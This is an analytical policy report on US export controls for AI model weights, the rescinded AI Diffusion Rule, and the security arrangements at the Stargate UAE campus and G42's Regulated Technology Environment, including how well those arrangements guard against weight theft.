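1. Classify the model, by counting its training operations and comparing it with the best open model. A model below the threshold could go anywhere that other US rules allowed.
2. Decide who would receive the weights. The developer's own subsidiary could use the licence exception. G42 would need a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse.
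3. Bring the site up to the security requirements, which had a deadline of 15 January 2026, and have an accredited assessor attest that it complied.
4. Obtain the chips separately, through a licence that counted against a national cap or from a company with validated status. A US company with universal status had to give BIS 180 days' notice of a new site and could install no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one unlisted country.
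5. Limit the work on the site to inference and modest fine-tuning, if the chips came through the validated programme.

The third of these steps would probably have been the hardest. FedRAMP High requires extensive documentation and testing, and the developer might not own the site. If G42 owned the building, the developer would have needed its cooperation on guards, windows and staff vetting.

Another clause allowed validated companies to keep covered weights in an unlisted country only if a company from the United States or a listed partner country owned or operated the facility. Even with national status, G42 could not have stored a covered US model in a facility that it both owned and ran. The clause therefore worked much like a US-operator requirement for weights, although a British or Japanese company would also have satisfied it.

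Microsoft's arrangement with G42 would probably have met this condition because the clause used the words "owned or operated". But the rule did not define who operates a facility when one company runs the building and another runs the servers. A company could have argued that running the cloud was enough, even if G42's employees controlled physical access. The security requirements would have partly closed that gap, since they applied to everyone with unescorted access regardless of employer.

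### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The guidance BIS issued the same day was about chips, specifically the use of Huawei's AI processors, the training of Chinese models on US hardware, and diversion. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the guidance did not address some subjects of the rule, including closed model weights.

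Announcing a rescission does not remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The department's web page said it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF of the same press release used "initiated". BIS promised a replacement and sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It withdrew that rule about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In its regulatory agenda, the government had referred to rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, which left open whether the weights control would survive.

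Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO did not rule on the rescission because it was only planned. But it found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it suspended every exporter's obligations, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress first. The decision did not oblige BIS to start enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

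The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the receiving office was. This requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new worldwide licence system, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rest of the rule. The guidance covers chips and associated equipment and does not mention weights, so 4E091 remained in the code but unenforced.

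The control was still in place on 7 August 2026, four weeks after the July rule that let approved UAE recipients receive chips without a licence. On that date, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the code, still contained the storage conditions for 4E091.

The AI Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and states that BIS never enforced them. Its summary does not name 4E091, but the rule almost certainly removes that entry, because it amends nine of the ten parts of the export regulations that the Diffusion Rule had changed, including the part that contains the control list and the one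 that set the licence requirement for weights. The tenth part covers the processing and duration of licences.

For about 18 months, US companies were legally subject to a control on model weights that their government had told them to ignore. Microsoft served US developers' models from the UAE during part of that time. If any of those models was above the threshold, storing it there was lawful only if the site met the security requirements, and Microsoft had no practical reason to have an assessor check. Prosecution looks very unlikely now that BIS has declared that it never enforced the rule.

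The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This addresses remote rental, which the earlier rules handled poorly, but not the copying of weights. US law on weights is now roughly the same as when Smith spoke to Reuters. There is no general licence requirement, though restrictions on particular end users and end uses still apply.

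### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can restrict a particular model without first publishing a regulation or inviting comments, by sending the company a letter saying that it needs a licence. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it binds only the company that receives it. In June 2026 the department used one to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension lasted until 30 June.

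Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, including Americans. Until an online service can sort its users by citizenship, shutting out all of them is the only quick way to comply with an order based on nationality. The provider usually knows a customer's payment details and rough location, but these don't establish citizenship, because foreign nationals may live in the US and Americans may live abroad. Business accounts are even harder to sort, since one account may serve thousands of employees whose passports the provider has never seen.

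The Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem. It controlled where the weights were and who held them, but not online access to the models. It also exempted foreign employees of US and partner companies from the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The June directive, by contrast, restricted the use of a model by people who would never hold its weights.

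Such a letter would have an even broader effect on a model hosted in the Gulf. Most users of an Abu Dhabi site, and probably most of its technicians, are foreign nationals, so screening people by nationality would preserve very little of the service. A US developer would have to comply wherever the servers were.

However, the letter would not remove the weights from Abu Dhabi, where they would remain on disk after the service stopped. A developer that ran its own servers there could delete them, and one that used confidential computing with a key server in the United States could refuse to release the decryption key the next time the service started. If G42 held a usable copy, a letter to the developer would not stop G42 from running it. The directive thus gives US companies a reason to keep control of both the machines and the keys, and that control affects whether the US government could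 use such a letter against a Gulf site.

It also worries Gulf customers, because a hospital or ministry that builds its systems on a closed US model could suddenly lose access over a dispute it has no part in. Open weights running on local machines don't carry that risk, and a government that wants "sovereign" AI may value this more than a closed model's extra ability.

### Whether a general rule is worth having

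BIS justified the Diffusion Rule by the risk of theft, because the most capable models could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. A general rule also has the advantage of covering every developer. The 2024 assurance agreement binds only Microsoft and G42, so another US company that brought its own model to Abu Dhabi would have no obligations under it. A published standard would also have let outsiders know what a site was supposed to do, which they still cannot learn because Microsoft's contract and licences are unpublished. Because the rule applied worldwide, it partly addressed the G42 executive's complaint that strict security drove customers to laxer competitors.

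Predictability also counts in its favour. The law that authorises US export controls calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Companies had four months to prepare for most of the Diffusion Rule and a year for its security requirements, so anyone planning a data centre could have budgeted for them. Companies can't budget for requirements that arrive in an unexpected letter.

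Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises critics' objections that the restrictions were too broad, would weaken US companies' position in the market, and would lead foreign competitors to fill the gap. NVIDIA opposed the rule from the start. These objections are serious when applied to national caps on chips, but they have less force against the weights control, because a US company with a well-secured site of its own could have used the exception without needing a licence. The control would mainly have restricted Gulf companies that wanted to hold frontier weights themselves, and they could have turned to open models from China.

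The control had several weaknesses. Training operations are an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and the comparison with open models would have led to disputes over benchmarks. Weights can be sent abroad electronically without passing through customs, and BIS would not have received notice of exports made under the exception. The licence requirement could restrain only companies that intended to comply, so any protection against theft had to come from the security requirements.

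Those requirements are the part of the Diffusion Rule most worth reviving, and they do not depend on chip quotas or country tiers. BIS could require anyone who keeps a frontier model abroad to use dedicated storage, cap outputs and undergo yearly outside assessments, and it could update the list as attacks change. It could also write these conditions into individual chip licences, but only where it still requires a licence, and approved recipients in the UAE have not needed one since July 2026.

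## The UAE-US AI campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover 10 square miles and have about 240 times the power capacity of the Microsoft site the CSIS group had toured seven months earlier. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated it could support up to 2.5 million of NVIDIA's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE's chip imports, so the campus depended on lifting that cap.

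### The agreement between the two governments

The campus is part of a wider agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The main US account of the UAE's promises is the White House fact sheet from the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. It would also bring its national security regulations closer to US ones, with "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology". The fact sheet does not mention model weights or who would operate the campus. The promise of US operation comes from the Commerce Department.

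The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* summarizes the agreement in a few paragraphs and refers to "robust US security standards" without naming any. The two governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. The group first met at the interagency level on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. At that meeting, US officials promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

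The agreement does not appear to be public. In a 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, members of the House asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion, which they would probably not have needed to do if it were available. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has described "Gold Standard" safeguards for the campus, including regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments, according to UAE Perspectives. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the auditors are supposed to check, or whether that includes the protection of model weights.

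### Who may operate the campus

The U.S. Department of Commerce has described the US role in several ways that do not quite match. The first is in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its press release for the launch, which describes a campus "built by G42 and operated in partnership with several US companies". Read plainly, this allows G42 to be one of the operators. G42 could run the buildings while US companies ran the cloud services inside them, as in the Microsoft arrangement.

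In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised more firmly that "American companies will operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services". Taken literally, this means US companies would run the buildings as well as the software, which would give them more control than Microsoft had at G42's sites.

The department also wrote that the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An approved provider does not have to be American, and the release does not identify who approves providers. Core42, G42's cloud business, might qualify. The restriction applies to the companies that take the capacity, which can then rent it to their own customers. This may be why the two governments promised in the same passage to improve know-your-customer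 checks.

A few days later, Lutnick answered critics in a post on X quoted by The National. He said the United States would authorise an advanced data centre only if it worked with "US government-approved Data Centre operators and cloud service providers", such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division. All six are American, but the post did not require operators to be American. A source also told The National that "approved UAE entities" would get the chips they needed. In November 2025, G42 received a licence for its own chips, which is more consistent with these statements than with the promise that American companies would operate the data centres.

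A press release or a post on X does not bind G42 or Oracle. A US-operator requirement becomes a legal duty when BIS writes it into an export licence or a regulation, and Lutnick's reference to authorisation suggests that the department had licences in mind. The wording also does not define what an operator has to do, and neither did the Diffusion Rule when it referred to facilities "owned or operated" by trusted companies.

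### The partners in Stargate UAE

On 22 May 2025, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that would be the first part of the campus. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI infrastructure, and Abu Dhabi is its first site outside the United States. The official launch statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), describes the cluster as "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle". NVIDIA supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies networking and network security. The statement does not specify SoftBank's role.

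G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, and its subsidiary Khazna is developing them. The partners had a completion date only for the first 200 megawatts and had not finalised the rest. The full cluster costs about $30 billion, according to a September 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

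The launch statement lists low-latency inference (quick answers to users) among the cluster's uses. The Commerce Department made a similar case for the whole campus, noting that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Serving models from the campus would put some model weights in Abu Dhabi, though not necessarily those of OpenAI's newest models.

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the partners had worked out the agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government". The announcement did not define OpenAI's role as operator or give any security terms.

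Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, used the launch to promote "digital sovereignty", saying that every UAE government agency would be able to connect its data to the world's most advanced models. The week before, Lutnick had described the campus as American-run. Both descriptions can be true if sovereignty means keeping the data in the country while Americans run the machines. They would conflict if the US government ordered OpenAI to cut off a UAE ministry, or if the UAE demanded access to something OpenAI wanted to withhold.

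### What "operate" covers

The word could refer to the building, the cloud service or both, and the public statements only partly specify who would control each function that affects weight security.

| Function | Public information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | G42 pays for them and Khazna develops them | Known |
| Chips | NVIDIA supplies them; the owner is unconfirmed | Partly known |
| Network links | Cisco supplies equipment and security; the administrator is unnamed | Partly known |
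| Staff with physical access | No published rules on staffing or guards | Unknown |
| Administrator rights | OpenAI and Oracle presumably hold them; the split between them is unpublished | Partly known |
| Encryption keys | No mention in the launch statements | Unknown |
| Power, cooling and other building systems | No mention of who runs them | Unknown |

Physical access is the most important gap. In an ordinary data-centre lease, the landlord's technicians maintain the power and cooling while the tenant's staff maintain the servers. If Stargate UAE follows this pattern, G42 employees will work in the building every day even though American companies "operate" the cluster. Whether those employees could reach the weights would depend on locks, escorts and the layout of the halls, none of which the partners' launch statements cover. Under a stricter arrangement, Oracle or OpenAI could control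 every door, which would be closer to Lutnick's promise.

Oracle probably holds most of the administrator rights. Ellison described the project as pairing "Oracle's AI-optimised cloud" with the UAE's infrastructure, which suggests that Oracle will run the cloud and OpenAI will run its models on it. OpenAI would then have to trust Oracle's administrators as well as its own staff, unless it used confidential computing. The GB300 supports confidential computing, but the launch statements don't mention it or where the encryption keys would be kept.

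Cisco is supplying "zero-trust" security, in which users and devices must prove their identity for each connection instead of being trusted because they are already inside the network. This makes it harder for an intruder who has taken over one machine to move to the next. It does less against an administrator who logs in with valid credentials and copies a file. A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the Diffusion Rule, would help with that, but the partners did not announce one. Cisco may not run the equipment it supplies, and whoever does will decide what may leave the site.

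A company that controls the power and cooling can shut the cluster down, but that control alone does not let it read anything on the cluster. G42 reportedly keeps the servers separate from these systems at its existing sites and could do the same here.

*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Owning the chips would not automatically give G42 passwords or keys. But if OpenAI and Oracle left after a dispute, G42 would still have the building and the hardware, including any disks with weights left on them. It would need only the right to use the building and hardware and somebody to run them.

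### The chip allowance and the first licences

The UAE might be able to import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, starting in 2025, according to Reuters sources quoted in the Arab Times. Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Commerce Department's press release contains a number. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the 500,000 a guaranteed quota and put G42's share at 20%, or 100,000 chips a year. The rest would go to US companies. At 500,000 a year, the UAE would need five years to import the 2.5 million chips in Heim's estimate for the campus, even if every chip went there.

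G42's yearly share of 100,000 chips is about what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire article, cites an estimate that a 72-chip GB300 system draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would fill roughly 1,400 systems and draw a little under 200 megawatts. This overlap makes the 80/20 split harder to interpret. If G42 owns Stargate UAE's chips, they might count towards its 20% even though Americans operate them. If Oracle owns them, they would count as American, and G42 could use its whole share elsewhere.

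Reuters reported in June 2025 that the deal was far from complete (*US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, The New Arab). Five sources said US officials had not yet decided on the security conditions for the chips or how to enforce the agreement. Four of them said the administration had no clear timetable for finishing the deal. Abu Dhabi would have to accept the US controls once they were defined, and could ask for changes that delayed approval further. Two sources expected a ban on Chinese technology at the campus and limits on employing Chinese nationals. Nobody in the report mentioned conditions for storing weights.

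US negotiators were in an awkward position because Trump had already presented the campus as a success, and arguing over conditions delayed a project that both presidents had launched in person. But the United States still controlled the chips, without which the campus was worth little.

BIS used that control in October 2025. It granted NVIDIA licences for chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but only for American companies with data centres in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. This first round included no chips for G42. It was the clearest case so far of the government applying the US-operator requirement, a promise in a press release that now determined who received chips. If Epoch AI is right that G42 will own Stargate UAE's chips, those chips would have needed a later licence.

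Tom's Hardware reported that later rounds would depend on the UAE's investment in the United States, which the two sides were to match dollar for dollar. Investment is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a server hall is secure. Some critics thought the United States had raised the yearly limit from an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips to 500,000 without asking for tighter security in return.

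### Supporters and critics of the deal

Supporters argued that the campus would spread American technology while keeping it under American control. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region". Patel and colleagues thought the risk of smuggling was exaggerated, because US cloud companies and firms closely linked to them would run most of the computing power. They also saw the Gulf as a source of electricity and capital that American data-centre builders lacked, and expected the deal to win customers before Huawei could make enough AI chips to export.

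Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips and other US technology. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that the UAE had reserved its most important technology partnerships for Americans, though Chinese companies remained interested in the region. Reuters had reported in June 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the UAE. The UAE therefore appears to have turned away from China in advanced AI, but much less completely in the rest of its technology sector.

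David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with smuggling. He wrote that the systems were large, "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", and that an inspector could count the racks. Patel and colleagues agreed that inspections were essential, since anyone with physical access to a chip could fake the location signal it sent to NVIDIA.

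Having an inspector count the racks is a good way to detect chip smuggling, but it wouldn't detect the theft of model weights. A thief could copy the weights, carry them out in a briefcase, and leave every rack in place.

Patel and colleagues were unusual among early commentators in treating the theft of weights separately. They recommended four layers of protection for any site in the UAE:

- Cyber security at least as good as that of leading US cloud companies, with US-led teams attacking the systems to find flaws.
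- Hardware controls that keep weights in secure enclaves, with monitoring and speed limits on every channel through which they could leave.
- Physical security, including surveillance and unannounced inspections.
- Staff screening and insider-threat training, with help from US and Emirati intelligence agencies.

Most of this matches RAND's advice, but relying on Emirati intelligence is more questionable. It could help catch a Chinese agent among the staff but would not protect the weights from the UAE itself, whose national security adviser chairs G42.

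Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling fairly well. Egan was more worried about remote access through the cloud, because a Chinese buyer could hide behind a shell company and because customer checks are harder to supervise when another country does them. The chipmaker TSMC had already made processors for Huawei after a front company placed the orders. Egan thought adequate guardrails were possible but very difficult, and would take a lot of government staff and attention.

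Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who had visited one of the UAE's data centres, told the same outlet that its controls were robust in many ways and that many sites barred Chinese nationals. But Adamson called the terms of the new deal "a bit hazy" and said the United States would find it hard to get chips back once they had been exported. Adamson said US cloud companies would operate about 80% of the exported computing power. The Commerce Department would therefore have to check on those companies as well as on G42.

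In Congress, Democrats mostly opposed the deal. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and seven colleagues wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 19 May. In the letter, Senate Democrats (2025) called the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia an immediate threat to national security and warned that they would send American technology and jobs abroad. Republicans were more divided. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, first called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails". On 27 June, the House Select Committee on China (2025) told Lutnick that the UAE deal could strengthen US dominance if it came with "appropriate guardrails".

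Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to the campus's location as well as to the UAE's links with China. They wrote in The Washington Post that putting so many chips in "another conflict-prone region" would be "a major unforced error" and hard to reverse. The National (2025) presented the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States as an answer to such concerns. The investment may address the complaint about jobs, but it does not make Abu Dhabi a safer place for a data centre. The 2026 war with Iran has since strengthened their objection to the location.

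In a letter of 11 February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether financial conflicts of interest had influenced the chip approval. They cited reports that Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, President Trump's cryptocurrency company, a few months before the deal. The letter does not establish that the purchase affected the security terms. If it did, the government would have had a reason other than security to accept weaker terms.

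### Construction by December 2026

IT Business Net wrote on 17 November 2026 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were "supposed to be live this year". Epoch AI's entry, updated the next day, lists the project as under construction with no computing capacity in operation. The campus therefore seems to have had nothing running at the start of December 2026, and OpenAI had no known weights there. Microsoft's chips in the UAE are at other sites.

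The opening date has slipped by at least a few months. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were working on the site. By June 2026 the target had become "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

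Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to begin operating in December 2026. It projected this date from building speeds elsewhere, because its latest satellite image was a year old and showed both buildings partly complete. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt was January 2028. G42 had said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

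The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others in October 2025. Since the Iranian attacks of 2026, the UAE has been considering spreading the rest of the campus over several sites. G42 told Reuters in September that work was going as planned.

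## G42's November 2025 licence and its security system

The October 2025 licences went only to American companies. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same limit. Microsoft's chips in the UAE are in a cloud that Microsoft runs, whereas G42 would own its chips and keep them inside a security system it designed, called the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE).

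### An approval with unpublished conditions

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The department wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some terms were still open on the day of the announcement. BIS would monitor compliance. "Reporting" could mean anything from a yearly count of chips to prompt notice of a break-in, and outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements cover model weights.

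The approval was small compared with the plans for the campus. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that 35,000 chips are enough for a 100-megawatt data centre and that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Deliveries were slow. The UAE's ambassador confirmed a first batch in May 2026 without giving its size, and according to Just Security, G42 had received no more chips by July. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) dates the rule that ended the need for such licences to 10 July. The unpublished conditions may therefore have applied to only part of the 35,000.

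In a statement carried by the UAE radio station Hit 96.7, G42 said the RTE would govern the licensed chips and was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The department's announcement does not mention the RTE, so the claim of approval comes only from G42. G42's statement also said the licence would speed up Stargate UAE. If some of the chips go there, the RTE could protect OpenAI's weights as well as G42's hardware.

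In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the department should publish the requirements. Soliman's reasons were mostly commercial. Chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what they had to build before committing money, and every trusted partner would follow the same rules on physical security, cyber security and leaks of technology to restricted countries. Soliman has long favoured American data centres in the Gulf and was criticising a "vague mandate" without trying to block the sale.

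Publishing the requirements could also improve security. A developer deciding whether to put a model in a G42 building could compare them with its own policy, and Congress could ask whether G42 had met them. Officials have good reason to keep guard schedules and network diagrams secret, but that reason hardly applies to the standard itself. BIS published detailed requirements for weight storage in the AI Diffusion Rule without describing any particular site.

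### What the Regulated Technology Environment contains

The RTE predates the licence. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, described the RTE as the system under which "approved UAE organizations" would hold regulated US technology, with the audits and government oversight promised for the campus. G42's February 2026 announcement gives the fullest description, listing four kinds of safeguard and one technical standard, but does not mention model weights. Most of the safeguards could still make weights harder to steal, depending on details that G42 has left out.

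The access controls matter most. Physical controls are the locks, badges and guards around the servers, and logical controls are the accounts and permissions that determine who can open a file. These could stop a visitor from removing a disk or an ordinary employee from browsing a folder of weights, but they do much less to restrain the people who administer them. G42 has not publicly disclosed whether an administrator could grant himself access to a US developer's model on its servers, or whether a second person would have to agree. The developer would want to know both, and would prefer that the second person be one of its own staff.

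Encryption could narrow that gap. Semafor reports that the computing part of G42's data centres uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for the hardware and software that do the encrypting. Commercial clouds also use such encryption, though Semafor calls it "military-level". A survey of company safety policies by the AI evaluation group METR (2025) quotes Amazon citing the same standard for its key-management service. The standard covers the quality of the encryption but doesn't determine who holds the keys. G42's description of the RTE also doesn't mention confidential computing, so the weights may be unprotected while a model is running.

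Semafor also reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres. Screening may keep out a planted agent, and it gives staff reason to think they are being watched. But nationality is a crude guide to loyalty, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee of any nationality, often years after the employee passed the checks.

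Continuous monitoring and logging come closest to detecting theft. A useful log would record who opened a weight file, from which machine, and how much data then left the network, so that an investigator could reconstruct the theft afterwards. To prevent the theft, an alarm has to cut the connection before the copying finishes, and copying may take only minutes on a fast link. G42's checks on computing load, meant to spot large training runs, would not help, because copying a file barely uses the AI chips. G42 has not explained whether a developer whose model runs in the RTE would see the logs, or whether an administrator could alter them.

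G42 could mean several things by "segregation mechanisms". It might keep licensed chips apart from its other hardware, one customer's work apart from another's, or the whole cluster apart from the office network. Each would help, because an attacker who got into one area would have to break into the next. The cluster would still not be isolated, because a model that answers the public needs a connection to the outside world and engineers need a way to install new versions. G42 says the purpose of the segregation is "controlled and compliant use" and mentions no cap on outgoing data like the one in the Diffusion Rule.

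The standard is NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue that G42 was already using in 2024. It includes measures directly relevant to theft, such as restrictions on removable disks and monitoring at the network's edge. But organisations choose which controls to adopt from it, and G42 now says only that its own are aligned with the catalogue's "principles". Two companies could both make that claim and offer very different protection. FedRAMP High, the standard in the Diffusion Rule, allows less variation because it fixes the set of controls. A list of the controls G42 chose, with an assessor's findings on each, would be far more informative than its claim of alignment.

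Audits of the RTE could answer many of these questions, but G42's description names no auditor. Government oversight also has a weakness, because the UAE is one of the two overseers and its national security adviser chairs G42. Both governments have an interest in catching violations that might send chips to China, but if an Emirati agency were suspected of theft, only the American overseer could be expected to object.

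### The assurance framework of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced a further layer, the Assurance Compute Framework. It presented the plan as a model for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on technology supply chains, which the UAE had joined in January. The framework has three main elements:

- Location checks, to verify where regulated chips are and who physically controls them.
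- A "common operating picture", meaning a continuously updated view of the chips' location, control and authorised use, with channels to regulators.
- Cryptographic tracking of how customers use the clusters, down to the level of tokens.

Counting tokens would presumably measure how much work the chips did and for whom. G42 has not explained how the cryptography would work.

The announcement stated an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, described it to a House committee as a voluntary pilot, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026). Helberg said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly using G42's clusters. The State Department was more careful after its March meeting with the UAE, calling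 the RTE "already operational" but saying that G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

By the summer, the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* said G42 was "piloting" the system, and described the tracking of every token and workload in the present tense. These accounts most likely mean that the RTE was in use by March 2026 and that the common operating picture reached a trial some time later. It is not public how many clusters the trial covers or whether anyone at BIS looks at the results. The chronology is less clear because G42 wrote in November 2025 that its licence built on a common operating picture that the two countries had already developed. It may have meant a shared understanding rather than a monitoring system.

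The framework addresses the main concern in the Washington debate about G42, that China could get the chips or use them remotely. A missing chip would fail its location check. An unexplained customer might show up in the usage records, if G42 had correctly identified its other customers. These checks would improve on occasional inspections, especially for remote rental, which counting racks can't detect.

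The framework's three measures could all miss a theft of model weights. Suppose a technician with a valid password copies a one-terabyte model to a disk and takes it home. Every chip is still in its rack, the customer list is unchanged, and the token count is unaffected because copying a model generates no tokens. Someone who buys the copy can then run it on other chips in another country, where G42 has no monitoring.

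The framework might help protect model weights indirectly. G42 wants it to verify the "integrity" and "origin" of workloads. If that works like the signed software record in confidential computing, a server could refuse to run an unapproved copying program. Location checks might also expose the removal of a whole server, disks included, and usage records might reveal someone running a stolen model on G42's own regulated chips. Detecting the copying itself would require measuring who read the weight files and how much data left the storage system afterwards. The RTE's logs may well contain both, but G42 has not listed either among the things regulators would see.

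### G42's own security levels for weights

G42 has a policy that covers the theft of weights. G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, after signing voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul the previous May. The company wrote it with help from METR and SaferAI, two AI safety organisations. Under the framework, G42 tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattack, and gives models with more dangerous abilities stronger protection through a higher "security mitigation level".

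The table combines the aims quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) with the measures in G42's own summary.

| Level | Aim | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special protection against theft | None; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Make theft highly unlikely, including by state-sponsored groups | Access controls, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights or key research secrets | Encryption, access that requires several people, zero-trust design |
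| 4 | Resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights | "Maximum security measures" |

These levels don't correspond to RAND's, despite the similar numbering. G42 intends its second level to make theft by a state-sponsored group highly unlikely, while RAND does not expect a system to stop most operations by the leading state-backed groups until SL4. The measures in G42's summary seem insufficient for that aim. Encryption first appears at level 3, although RAND expects it of organisations with fairly modest security. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same stated aim, and the summary gives no specific measure that separates them. Microsoft's policy is more specific at the top of its scale. According to METR's quotation of the policy, Microsoft expects physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world for models that pose a critical risk.

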